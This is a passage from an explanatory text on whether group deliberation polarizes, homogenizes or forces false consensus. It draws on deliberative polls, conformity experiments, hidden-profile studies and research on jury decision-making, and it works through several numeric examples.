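On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions within the groups also became more alike. In a working paper of the same title, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) add that the division between the two cities grew significantly. People's private answers shifted too, so they were not merely pretending to agree. Any of the three mechanisms could still have caused the shift, since comparing oneself with others or repeating a view can change what a person privately thinks.

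The experiment was small and had no politically mixed groups for comparison. Its groups were like-minded and were also told to seek consensus, and either condition might produce convergence. The experiment shows what can happen when Boulder residents talk only to each other, but most mini-publics try to avoid this by bringing different people together.

### How to measure the three shifts

In a much larger study, *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 21 deliberative polls, in which groups are mixed and don't have to reach a joint decision. They looked for polarization and two other changes that critics expect from group discussion: homogenization, where views within a group become less spread out, and opinion domination, where the group's average view moves towards the initial view of its socially advantaged members. Opinion domination concerns only where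 opinions end up, so it can occur even if everyone speaks for the same length of time.

With attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1, let m₁ and m₂ be the group's mean before and after discussion, and s₁ and s₂ its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the views are. Then

homogenization = s₁ − s₂

polarization = (m₂ − m₁) × S

domination = (m₂ − m₁) × R

S is 1 if the group began above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it began below. R is 1 if the advantaged members' initial mean was above the whole group's and −1 if it was below. A positive result means the change in question occurred, and a negative one means the opposite occurred, which in the case of polarization is moderation.

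Suppose four people discuss the nuclear waste site, and the graduates count as the advantaged members.

| | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer (graduate) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Teacher (graduate) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Lorry driver | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shop assistant | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Homogenization is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The group's mean began above 0.5 and rose by 0.1, so polarization is also 0.1. The graduates began at 0.4, below the group's mean of 0.6, so R is −1 and domination is −0.1. The group's views became more alike and, on average, more extreme, but they moved away from the graduates' starting position.

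These figures don't show whether the change was good. The lorry driver may have described a safer route the engineer hadn't known about, or the graduates may just have got tired of arguing.

### Results from 21 deliberative polls

The polls took place in the United States, Britain, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria, and five of them were online. They involved 5,736 people in 372 small groups and covered 139 issues. Luskin and colleagues counted each group's discussion of one issue as a separate case, which gave 2,601 "group-issue pairs". They measured domination by gender, by education, by income and by all three combined.

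| Change | Share of pairs in which it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

These averages are tiny. In a group of twenty, two people each moving 0.1 closer to the mean can produce more homogenization than the average group had. Slightly more groups moderated than polarized, and slightly more moved away from their advantaged members' initial view than towards it.

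The average participant's attitude moved by about 0.2 on the scale, in one direction or the other, so this result was not due to people keeping their original opinions. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further, whether advantage was defined by gender, education or income.

The results are strong evidence against Sunstein's "law" as a claim about all deliberation. Sunstein had conceded in 1999 that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize. He attributed this to the materials participants receive, which include claims on each side, whereas participants in the experiments behind his law had to supply the arguments themselves.

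### Does a figure near 50% mean good deliberation?

Luskin and colleagues also conclude that participants changed their views mainly by weighing the merits. They reason that if people were mostly seeking approval and deferring to confident speakers, all three changes would occur in well over half of the cases. Weighing the merits should instead correct distortions in the views people arrive with, which could move them in either direction. Partisan media and segregated neighbourhoods push some views too far from the middle, while inattention and ignorance leave others too close to it. If these forces are about equally strong, good deliberation should polarize about half of the groups and moderate the rest.

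The argument depends heavily on that assumption, which Luskin and colleagues offer only as the safest guess. If 70% of groups instead arrived with views that were too extreme, perfect deliberation would polarize only the other 30%. The observed rate of 45.4% would then mean that at least 15% of groups had moved the wrong way.

An average near zero can also result from large movements in opposite directions that cancel out. Polarization and domination are both measured as the change in a group's mean, with a plus or minus sign for its direction. Across the 21 polls, the average opinion of a whole sample moved by about 0.09 per issue, so the groups' means must typically have moved at least that far. If 45.4% of groups polarized by 0.077 and the rest moderated by 0.104, the signed average would be −0.022, as in the table.

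These measures would also fail to reveal a biased briefing. A booklet that raised everyone's support for the waste site by 0.1 would polarize the groups that began above the midpoint and moderate those that began below it. Over many issues, these effects could average out to almost nothing. There is some evidence that participants' views shift in a shared direction. Myers and Mendelberg (2013), in *Political Deliberation*, describe an analysis by Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger of 65 questions from deliberative polls. It did not find the general shift towards liberal positions that one critic had predicted, but participants did become more egalitarian, more cosmopolitan and more concerned with collective interests. This could be what people conclude when they consider everyone affected, or it could reflect what organizers presented to them.

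The contrast between social pressure and weighing the merits is also too sharp, since people can polarize entirely by listening to reasons, as the five people in the example of the lopsided pool did. Low rates of polarization in deliberative polls may therefore reflect balanced information more than freedom from social pressure. That would still be a success for the design, since a balanced pool of arguments is part of the ideal.

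James Fishkin, who co-wrote the study, developed the deliberative poll, and the study's conclusion favours his method over others. Anyone can check the calculations because the data are public, so the risk of bias is greater in the interpretation. Luskin and colleagues found slightly more moderation than polarization and took this as a sign that deliberation was correcting distortions from outside, but their theory could have explained a small difference in the other direction just as easily.

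In these polls, discussion usually did not make groups more extreme or draw them towards the views of men, graduates and the well-off. This is evidence that discussion need not have these effects, but other evidence is needed to show that participants also moved closer to their full-consideration attitudes.

### Which conditions matter?

*Beyond Polarization* cites a 2023 review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarization, about half of which found an increase in polarization and half a decrease. It is therefore useful to ask what distinguishes the groups that polarize from those that do not.

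In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) studied discussions in which people were randomly assigned to tables. In June 2010, the organization AmericaSpeaks brought nearly 3,000 people to meetings in nineteen American cities to discuss the national debt. Organizers handed out shuffled cards with table numbers at the door. Most tables had about ten people, so some were mostly liberal and others mostly conservative by chance. Each table had a trained moderator and balanced reading material. Participants privately rated six ways of reducing the deficit, such as taxing the rich or cutting defence, before and after a day of discussion.

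People who had more conservatives at their table ended up more conservative than similar people who sat with more liberals. But neither conservatives at conservative tables nor liberals at liberal tables shifted especially far. Esterling and colleagues conclude that there was no ideological polarization, and they report the same pattern at a 2007 Californian meeting on health care.

This is closer to Sunstein's view than it first appears. Drawing everyone at a conservative table to the right pushes the table further in the direction it already leaned, as Sunstein predicts. Esterling and colleagues tested for a stronger version, in which the pull accelerates as people hear more from their own side. Their model compares people at different tables after allowing for changes common to all, so it does not directly show whether conservative tables finished further to the right than they began.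 Who people sat with clearly affected their opinions, even with moderators and balanced materials.

Other results from the same event suggest that more than party loyalty was involved. People at the same table shifted together on particular proposals in ways that their ideology did not explain. Among participants who found the discussion informative, liberals tended to move towards spending cuts and conservatives towards taxing the rich. People may call a discussion informative because it persuaded them, but party loyalty would not move them towards the other side's position.

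Esterling and colleagues argue that conformity cannot explain the changes, because participants filled in the final questionnaire privately. But the Colorado groups also answered privately, and their views had still become more extreme. People who answer privately don't need to pretend, but their answers will still reflect any real change of mind that the group's influence has already caused.

A 2015 paper by Grönlund, Herne and Setälä reports an experiment in Finland that bears on whether moderators and rules can keep like-minded groups from polarizing. Esterling and colleagues cite it as evidence that a deliberative design can prevent polarization, and Luskin and colleagues list it among studies with results broadly like their own. *Beyond Polarization*, however, lists it among the studies in which deliberation made polarization worse. If the first two descriptions are right, having like-minded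 members is not enough to make a group polarize, and part of what happened in Colorado came from the way the discussions were run.

### Did people trade places?

A group's average and spread don't show which members changed their ratings. Suppose three people rate the waste site 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and after discussion the three ratings are 3, 5 and 7. The first and third people may each have moved one point towards the middle. But the first may instead have risen to 5 and the second fallen to 3, which would suggest that those two reconsidered more seriously.

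*Beyond Polarization* measures this reshuffling, which it calls opinion mixing, with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

In the first case, all three pairs of people keep their order, so τ is 1. In the second, one pair swaps, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Lower values mean more mixing.

The researchers applied this to two online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with the technology company Meta, comparing participants with control groups that only answered the questionnaires. In the 2022 poll, which covered 32 countries, τ was lower for participants than for the control group on 69 of 71 questions. In the 2023 poll, it was lower on 41 of 44.

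The effect is consistent but small. In 2022 the median τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group. This means about 38% of pairs of people swapped places after deliberation, compared with 35% in the control group, who only answered the same questions twice. Most of the swapping therefore came from people giving unstable answers. A shared drift towards the middle would not easily explain the extra swapping, but people could also have swapped places because the discussion confused them.

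Views in both control groups converged slightly without deliberation: the median variance (the square of the standard deviation) fell by about 6% to 7%. If a typical small group in the 21 polls began with a standard deviation of 0.25, the same effect would reduce it by 0.007 to 0.009, which is more than half of the average homogenization that Luskin and colleagues found. This is only a rough comparison between different polls and questions, but it suggests that discussion itself homogenized groups even less than the 59.5% figure implies.

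Deliberation made the outcome less predictable. In 2022, disagreement grew among participants on 39% of the questions, compared with 3% in the control group. In 2023, the figures were 9% and 2%. Forums with the same format can thus bring people closer together on some proposals and push them further apart on others.

In "Shaping Our Future", groups shifted towards the side that received more support in the discussion transcripts, and the shift included members who had said nothing on the proposal. The link was stronger where speakers backed their points with examples or anecdotes, which fits the idea that arguments matter. But the novelty of the statements made no detectable difference, even though new arguments should change minds if polarization comes from a lopsided pool of arguments. A language model rated novelty, perhaps badly. Participants may also have formed their views from the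 briefing and then spoken in support of them, so the link does not prove that the speeches caused the shift.

### When organizers cannot rely on the polls

The experiments suggest that the mix of views in the room and the supply of balanced information matter most. Random seating helps only if the forum has recruited people who disagree. Climate Assembly UK had almost no volunteers who were unconcerned about climate change, so most of its tables would have lacked one however the organizers arranged the seats. Briefings can supply some of the missing arguments, but not replies to the points participants raise in discussion.

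Sunstein points out that organizers cannot decide how much variety of views a group needs without making some judgment about the question being discussed. A forum on nuclear waste should probably include people who distrust the government's engineers. To decide whether it should also include someone who believes radiation is harmless, the organizers have to judge how seriously to take that belief before the discussion that is supposed to test it.

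The group's task also matters. Deliberative polls discourage participants from announcing their overall position or holding a show of hands, so they have less to conform to and less reason to keep repeating a stance. Luskin and colleagues expect more homogenization when a group has to decide something together, and they suspect that pressure to agree also makes polarization and domination more likely. They note that there is little systematic evidence on the effects of particular design features. Their 21 polls therefore don't directly show that a citizens' assembly that votes on its recommendations would avoid these problems, and they are even weaker evidence about a consensus conference, where fifteen people have to sign one report.

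## Is agreement sincere when a group must agree?

Suppose fifteen people spend four days on the nuclear waste question, and all of them sign a report that recommends waiting for the railway. Fourteen agree with the recommendation. The fifteenth still thinks the waste should move now, but by Sunday evening she is tired of being the only one who objects, so she signs. Readers of the report cannot tell that she disagrees.

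A false consensus is public agreement that some members do not privately share. (Psychologists also use the phrase for overestimating how many people agree with oneself.) In ideal discourse everyone has to accept the norm on its merits, so the nurse's signature should not count. It would count if someone had changed her mind by showing her that the present storage was safe for another ten years.

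### Persuasion and conformity

Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, distinguish private acceptance, in which a person comes to think the group is probably right, from compliance, in which she goes along because she wants the group to accept her. In the classic conformity experiment, reported in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, the psychologist Solomon Asch (1956) asked groups of about eight male students to call out which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one student in each group was a real subject. The others were working with Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line off by at least three-quarters of an inch. The real subject heard nearly all of their answers before his own turn.

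The 123 subjects gave wrong answers in 36.8% of these rounds. Another 37 students, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, were wrong 0.7% of the time. About a quarter of the subjects never followed the majority, and another quarter followed it in eight or more of the twelve rounds.

The majority offered no arguments and did not look at the subject, so its influence came entirely from its agreement. Some subjects may still have believed what they said, since being contradicted by seven people gives a person some reason to doubt his own eyes. But according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, most of those who conformed privately knew that the majority was wrong. Conformity fell by about 80% when one of the others disagreed with the majority. Asch also warned against seeing only submission in the result, because most answers were correct despite the pressure.

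In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid a randomly chosen group for correct answers, the rate fell to 25%. Money gives people a reason to report what they see, so at least some of the unpaid errors were probably compliance. Subjects also answered political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power, with a conformity rate of 38%. That figure is harder to interpret, because someone without a firm view on trade unions may reasonably take other people's views into account.

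Mallinson and Hatemi tried to separate the two kinds of influence in a real discussion. In 2013 they recruited 58 people, nearly all students, at Penn State, where the university had fired its revered football coach, Joe Paterno, after a child abuse scandal. Each person in the treatment group discussed the firing for 30 to 45 minutes with people who all disagreed with them, and gave their opinion privately before and after. Mallinson and Hatemi concluded that 33% of the treatment group changed their opinion because of information delivered socially, 10% because of social pressure alone and 10% because of information alone.

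The treatment group had 34 people, so 10% is about three people. The largest category is also the least clear, because students encountered the information and the pressure together. A student who heard a new fact from several people who disagreed with him might not know whether the fact or the pressure changed his mind.

### Facts that only one member knows

People can agree sincerely without having heard all the evidence that the group's members know. Suppose three panel members are choosing between opening the waste site now and waiting for the railway, and there are seven arguments for waiting and four for opening, all equally good. All three members know the four arguments for opening and one of those for waiting. Each also knows two arguments for waiting that the others have never heard. Everyone therefore arrives with four arguments for opening and three for waiting, and prefers to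 open the site, even though the arguments they know between them favor waiting by seven to four.

The members would change their minds if they told each other everything they knew. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, argue that groups often fail to do this. A fact that several people know has more chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact has probability p of mentioning it, and n people know it, then

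chance that the fact comes up = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3, an argument that all three members know has a 66% chance of coming up, while one that only one member knows has a 30% chance. On average the group will hear 2.6 arguments for opening and 2.5 for waiting, so the discussion leaves out most of the advantage of waiting. People also tend to recall and offer arguments for the option they already prefer, which here is the wrong one.

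Stasser and Titus tested this with groups of four students who had to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and each of the others had four. When every member had read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. In the remaining groups, each member had read about only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. Together, the members still had all the information, and the researchers had warned them that what each had read might differ. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

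Discussion mostly reinforced the mistake. In the groups where the information favoured candidate B, private support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it. The students gave their final preferences on a private questionnaire, so their support was sincere. The seven groups that did find the best candidate all happened to include at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

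The facts that a group neglects are often the ones that matter to its decision. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what every member already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Neither experiment shows that the need to agree caused the problem, because neither compared these groups with groups that were free to disagree. But the need to agree could easily make the problem worse. If the nurse alone knows something about the site that counts against the emerging consensus, she must remember it and be willing to reopen a question that the others regard as settled.

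### Jurors who would have decided otherwise

Jurors in serious criminal trials have more at stake than students judging lines. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) used questionnaires from 3,497 jurors who had served in such trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. After the trial, each juror reported the verdict she would have reached as a "one-person jury", and Waters and Hans compared these answers with the jury's actual decision.

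In 38% of the juries, at least one juror would privately have decided differently. The article's abstract mistakenly describes this as over one-third of jurors, but the article's figures show 351 such jurors, or about 10%. Of these, 82 disagreed openly, holding out until the jury failed to reach a verdict. The other 269, about one in thirteen of all jurors, went along with the majority.

The share of juries with a dissenter rises to 46% or 54% under other definitions of the jury's decision. Many defendants faced several charges, and the question did not specify which charge it referred to.

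Among jurors who disagreed with the majority, 35% of those who would have acquitted held out, compared with 12.5% of those who would have convicted. Even so, 108 jurors who would have acquitted gave way to a majority for conviction.

The 269 jurors may not all have voted against their beliefs. As Waters and Hans acknowledge, some may have taken "one-person jury" to mean their opinion before anyone else had influenced it, so a juror whom the others had honestly persuaded would look like a dissenter. The data give this reading some support. Over 40% of the jurors who went along said they had changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about 25% of the others, and only 17% of those who went along voted the same way from the first ballot to the last.

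However, persuasion does not explain all of the agreement. The jurors who went along with the verdict rated their satisfaction with it at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 6.1 among jurors who agreed with it. They were also more likely to feel that one or two people had dominated the discussion, and less likely to feel that they had enough time to express their views. Jurors who had been persuaded by a better argument would have less reason to complain.

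Other jurors may have been thinking about the law. Those who went along considered the legally correct outcome less fair than the majority did (4.6 against 5.5). A juror might believe that the law required a conviction, vote for it, and still say that she would have acquitted if it had been entirely up to her. She would have put her duty before her own sense of justice without giving in to the other jurors. One in thirteen is therefore a rough estimate of false consensus. It is probably too high if many jurors misread the question, though some who gave in may have been unwilling to admit it.

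### Voting against one's own evidence

A juror can also vote against her own evidence when nobody is pressuring her and she wants only the right verdict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) make this argument with a mathematical model in *Convicting the Innocent*. Suppose a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and each of twelve jurors privately receives a signal, "guilty" or "innocent", that is correct 80% of the time. The jurors cannot talk to each other. The court convicts if all twelve vote guilty and acquits otherwise.

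Imagine a juror whose signal is "innocent", and who assumes that the others will vote according to their signals. If even one of them votes to acquit, her vote makes no difference. It matters only if the other eleven all vote guilty, so she should decide as if they had. Each "guilty" signal multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and her own signal divides them by 4. The odds of guilt are then

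4¹¹ / 4 = 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 to 1

So she votes guilty, against the only evidence she has.

If everyone reasoned this way, all twelve would vote guilty whatever their signals were. The other eleven votes would then provide no evidence, so she should go back to trusting her own signal. In the stable outcome, if jurors think the two errors are equally bad, those with an "innocent" signal vote guilty about 81% of the time. At that rate, eleven guilty votes are just strong enough evidence to balance one "innocent" signal.

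| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendant convicted | Guilty defendant acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone follows her signal | Less than one in 200 million | 93% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 14% | 37% |
| Seven votes to convict, everyone follows her signal | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The first row shows why people usually defend unanimity as a protection for the innocent, but it assumes that jurors don't vote strategically. If they do, a bare majority does better than unanimity on both errors. Jurors have no reason to vote strategically under majority rule in this example. If six of the other eleven vote guilty and a juror's own signal is "innocent", the evidence is evenly balanced, so she loses nothing by following her signal. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also show that under unanimity, a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person.

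Some people do vote as this reasoning predicts. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six in the laboratory. Under the unanimity rule, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed the other way. The theory predicted individual votes better than group decisions.

Real jurors can also talk. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either communication or the possibility of a mistrial to the model, and shows that jurors may then do best by voting sincerely. When they do, unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule. Suppose the twelve jurors announce their signals, eight for guilt and four for innocence. Everyone can then work out that the odds of guilt are 4⁸ / 4⁴ = 256 to 1. The four jurors with "innocent" signals still vote against their own evidence, but they do so because they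 have heard the others' evidence, which the juror in the original argument had to imagine.

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in the laboratory. Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different outcomes, much as theory predicts. Free discussion greatly reduced the differences and improved decisions under every rule. Participants consistently revealed their private information, although in some groups their interests conflicted.

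Stasser and Titus's groups left much more unsaid, but their task was very different. In Goeree and Yariv's experiment, each person had one signal, which took a second to report, and knew that the others had one too. Stasser and Titus's students, who were choosing a president, had to recall dozens of details and guess which ones the others had not seen. A forum on nuclear waste is more like the students' task, so Goeree and Yariv's result does not show that the decision rule would hardly matter there. It does suggest that organizers should get people to state what they know before what they want.

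### What is unanimity worth?

A member who can block a decision is hard to ignore. In the experiment on gender and voting rules, unanimity brought outnumbered women closer to an equal share of the talk. But it may not improve the discussion in other ways. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen suggests that unanimity does less to promote discussion than some people have thought.

Requiring unanimity can make people more honest. Suppose every council member believes a proposed waste site is the best option, but each would like to tell voters that she opposed it. Under majority rule, each can vote against the site and hope that the others approve it. If all of them must vote the same way, nobody can do this. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) tested this in *The Value of Consensus* by paying laboratory subjects a bonus for voting for a particular option, whatever the group decided. Under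 majority rule, 20% to 26% of the subjects tended to misreport their information so that others would vote for the unrewarded option while they collected the bonus. When the group had to reach consensus, the estimated share was zero, and groups made the best decision more often.

These subjects exchanged simple messages about their information and did not debate, so the experiment captures a benefit of consensus without its main drawback, which is the social pressure to agree. A lone dissenter in a real forum has to disappoint people she has just spent several days with. Whether the rule makes agreement more sincere on balance probably depends on whether members are more tempted to pose for an outside audience or to please the people in the room. Most members of a mini-public have no voters to answer to, so they probably have less reason to pose.

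Waters and Hans point out that unanimity also makes a decision look more legitimate. They compare juries with panels of appeal judges, who sometimes join a majority whose view they do not share. A court may have good reasons to want a verdict that looks united, since it has to decide whether someone goes to prison. But when a forum's agreement is supposed to show that a norm is acceptable to everyone, hiding doubts removes the information needed to test that claim.

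### Ways to agree less

Myers and Mendelberg point out that the small groups in a deliberative poll have to agree only on which questions to ask the experts. Suppose instead that a panel of twelve must decide unanimously when to open the waste site. If, after discussion, nine members want to wait for the railway and three want to open the site at once, the panel can only keep talking, give up, or persuade the three to sign something they do not believe.

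If a group of twelve split nine to three, a secret ballot would record the split while protecting the three from their colleagues. But it would also free all twelve from having to justify their votes, so someone could vote for a reason she would be ashamed to give. If the group must still be unanimous, secrecy only postpones the problem, because the others know that somebody disagrees and will keep looking for an answer to the objection.

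Among jurors who agreed with the verdict, 37% reported that their jury had used a secret ballot, compared with 47% of those who disagreed but went along and 53% of those who held out. A secret ballot may have helped doubters stand firm, but divided juries may also have been more likely to use one. Dissenters also tended to sit on juries that took their first vote earlier, perhaps before members had heard each other's reasons. An early vote may also be another sign of a difficult case.

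Unlike a secret ballot, a minority report identifies the dissenters, but it also gives their reasons. The three members would explain in writing why they would open the site now, and the government could judge whether the other nine had answered them. The option of a minority report might also help during the discussion. In the line experiments, one open dissenter greatly weakened the majority's influence, so if the nurse knows that she can publish her objection, she may speak up sooner and find that two others share it. This is an inference from experiments on students judging lines, and shy members may still prefer a ballot to signing a dissent.

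The panel could also agree about what matters without agreeing about what to do. All twelve might accept that accidents on the valley road and leaks from the current storage are both serious risks, while nine worry more about the accidents and three about the leaks. This is close to the "metaconsensus" that Curato and colleagues recommend. Members have less reason to feign agreement because nobody has to give up a conclusion. But they may sign a statement so vague that it commits them to nothing, such as "safety is important." Private questionnaires offer a partial check, because they can show whether each member's ranking of the risks fits her choice of policy.

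## What do trial juries show about how groups reason?

A trial jury has to decide whether the defendant is guilty, and cannot settle for a vague statement that everyone is willing to sign. Its verdict may send someone to prison. Jurors are ordinary people with a legal duty to decide from the evidence they heard in court, and most of them, unlike the members of a citizens' assembly, did not volunteer. Juries therefore show how people reason together when the outcome matters and when the group includes some who would have declined an invitation to a weekend forum.

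The comparison with policy forums has limits. A jury mostly decides what happened, but a forum on nuclear waste must also decide which risks are worth taking. Jurors have no moderator and usually cannot call witnesses of their own. In a criminal trial, they must also acquit unless the prosecution has proved its case, whereas ideal discourse gives no side such an advantage. Evidence from juries probably applies best to the factual parts of a policy question, such as how often lorries skid off the valley road.

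### Studying a closed room

After researchers taped several American juries in 1955, protests led the federal government and most states to ban access to jury rooms, so researchers have had to study juries in other ways. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies published between 1955 and 1999. Two-thirds of them used mock juries, whose members watch or read about a trial and then deliberate. Researchers can record everything a mock jury does and change one feature of the trial at a time. But the typical mock jury had only 30 minutes to deliberate, and no defendant's freedom depended on its verdict. *The Hung Jury* (Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues) points out that someone who goes along with the others in a simulation might refuse to in a real trial if it meant convicting a person she thought innocent.

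Other researchers question real jurors after the trial. These jurors' verdicts had real consequences, but they may misremember the discussion, and those who ended up on the winning side may forget they ever had doubts.

The third method is to ask judges how they would have decided the same cases. In the 1950s the lawyer Harry Kalven and the social scientist Hans Zeisel did this for 3,576 criminal trials. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of them. The jury was more lenient in 19% and harsher in 3%. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance. Juries convicted in about two-thirds of trials and judges would have convicted in even more, so the two would have agreed in about 61% by chance alone. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.4.

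A judge's opinion also can't establish whether a jury was right. Some of the judges knew facts that the jury never heard, and where judge and jury agreed, both may have been wrong. Judges may also evaluate a jury by its result. In the later study of four urban courts whose data Waters and Hans used, judges and prosecutors rated the juries after they knew the outcome. They generally thought that jurors had understood the case, but expressed doubts about juries that had failed to reach a verdict.

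### Does the first ballot settle the verdict?

Kalven and Zeisel also interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct each jury's first vote. The side with a majority on that ballot won more than 90% of the time. They concluded that "with very few exceptions the first ballot decides the outcome of the verdict" (quoted in Abramson 2007, *Anger at Angry Jurors*). If they were right, deliberation does little more than get the minority to agree with the majority.

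Devine and colleagues combined results from many later studies, mostly of mock juries. The table shows what happened to juries of twelve that began divided.

| Jurors for guilt at the start | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | Deadlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 25 | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 | 24 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| 6 | 38 | 9 | 15 | 14 |
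| 5 | 21 | 1 | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | 19 | 0 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 | 12 | 1 |

From these figures and similar ones for juries of six, Devine and colleagues derive a rule of thumb. A jury will probably convict if ten or more members favour guilt at the start and acquit if seven or fewer do, while eight or nine is "basically a toss-up". The rule only partly fits the figures. Juries that began with nine votes for guilt either convicted or deadlocked, and most that began with seven reached no verdict. Real juries deadlock far less often, in about 6% of trials in large American cities, so the middle rows are a poor guide to what happens in court.

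The table also shows that eight jurors who favoured acquittal usually won, while eight who favoured conviction usually did not. An earlier analysis of twelve studies found that two-thirds majorities prevailed 94% of the time when they favoured acquittal and 67% of the time when they favoured conviction. The two rates would be equal if only the size of the majority mattered. The most likely explanation is the standard of proof, because a juror who argues for acquittal only has to raise a reasonable doubt, and the others have to remove it. In *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?*, a study of mock juries in a rape case, 16 of the 19 jurors who changed their verdict after discussion moved from guilty to not guilty.

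This leniency may be weaker in real trials. In Kalven and Zeisel's data, ten juries split evenly on the first ballot, and half of them convicted. In another study of real jurors, 71% of 24 evenly split juries convicted.

### Why the prediction does not make talk idle

A jury's first ballot can predict its verdict without causing it, because strong evidence affects both. In *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials*, Garvey, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues analysed the first votes of 3,000 real jurors and found that jurors were more likely to vote guilty when the evidence against the defendant was stronger. If a video shows the defendant committing the robbery, for example, most jurors will vote guilty on the first ballot and still think so after deliberating.

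Suppose that in 80 of 100 trials the evidence is clear and the first majority always wins. In the other 20 the evidence is close, discussion alone decides the verdict, and the first majority wins half the time. The first ballot then predicts 80 + 10 = 90 of the 100 verdicts, which is close to what Kalven and Zeisel found, even though it has no influence on the verdicts in the close trials.

Many first ballots also reflect some discussion, because juries often don't vote right away. In the four-court study, about two in ten jurors said that their jury first voted right at the start, four in ten said early on, and four in ten said in the middle or later. *Are Hung Juries a Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) reports from the same survey that 20% of jurors had not begun to form an opinion before deliberation started. A quarter of jurors said that deliberation changed their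 minds about the verdict.

Experiments can separate the influence of arguments from the influence of the number of people on each side. In one that Devine and colleagues describe, mock juries began with a two-thirds majority, but in some of them two members of the majority argued for the other side. Jurors' opinions followed the number of arguments for each verdict rather than the number of people who had initially favoured it. This suggests that majorities usually win because they offer more arguments, which is a more respectable reason than conformity. But a majority could still win with several mediocre arguments when the minority has a single excellent one.

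Other experiments found that factors unrelated to reasons affected verdicts. When evenly split mock juries voted one after another, 75% acquitted if supporters of acquittal voted first, compared with 61% if supporters of conviction did. A study of juries that considered three charges found that the content of the discussion mattered most for the first charge. Devine and colleagues take this to mean that the later votes mainly reflected pressure from the larger faction.

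Kalven and Zeisel proposed that such influences matter most when the evidence is close, because jurors are then freer to follow their sentiments and prejudices. Later research largely supports this "liberation hypothesis". Hostile pretrial publicity, for example, has little effect when the evidence is very weak or very strong, and the most effect when it is in between. Juries thus come closest to letting the better argument win when one argument is much better. Policy forums seldom get such clear-cut questions, because governments rarely convene them when the answer is obvious.

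### When the first majority loses

Hans and colleagues compared first ballots with final verdicts in the four courts. In 89 cases a strong majority initially favoured conviction, and the jury acquitted in 11 of them (12%). In 71 cases a strong majority initially favoured acquittal, and the jury convicted in 3 of them (4%). This difference fits the leniency found in mock juries, but with only 14 reversals it could be due to chance.

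These reversals show that a minority can win against a strong majority, though perhaps not a minority of one. Abramson notes that the study does not define a "strong majority", so these were not necessarily cases of one juror against eleven. The first-ballot counts also rely on jurors' memories. Nobody knows whether the 11 defendants were innocent, or whether the minority won by pointing out a gap in the evidence or by holding out longer than the others. The jurors' agreement is no more certain to be sincere in these cases than when the majority wins.

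Jurors in the minority seem to need allies to hold out. In the four-court study, 19 of the 42 deadlocked juries whose final vote is known ended with only one or two dissenters, but nearly all the deadlocked juries had been much more evenly divided on the first ballot. The last dissenters were therefore probably not just lone eccentrics refusing to listen. Kalven and Zeisel had noticed the same pattern, and inferred that a juror can hold out to the end only if others agreed with her at the beginning.

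In a Japanese experiment, Kameda and Sugimori (1995) formed mock juries of six in which four members favoured the death penalty and two opposed it. Half of the juries first met in groups of three, with both opponents in the same group, where they outnumbered the one supporter. Juries that met as a whole from the start usually chose the death penalty, while those that first met in threes never did, and most of them deadlocked. The organizers of a forum could use the same arrangement to protect a minority or to manufacture opposition, and participants might not notice either.

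### Starting from the evidence or from a vote

Some juries vote as soon as they sit down and then argue about the verdict, while others go through the evidence before voting. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983), in *Inside the Jury*, called the first style verdict-driven and the second evidence-driven. Of the mock juries they studied, 28% were verdict-driven, 35% were evidence-driven and the rest were mixed.

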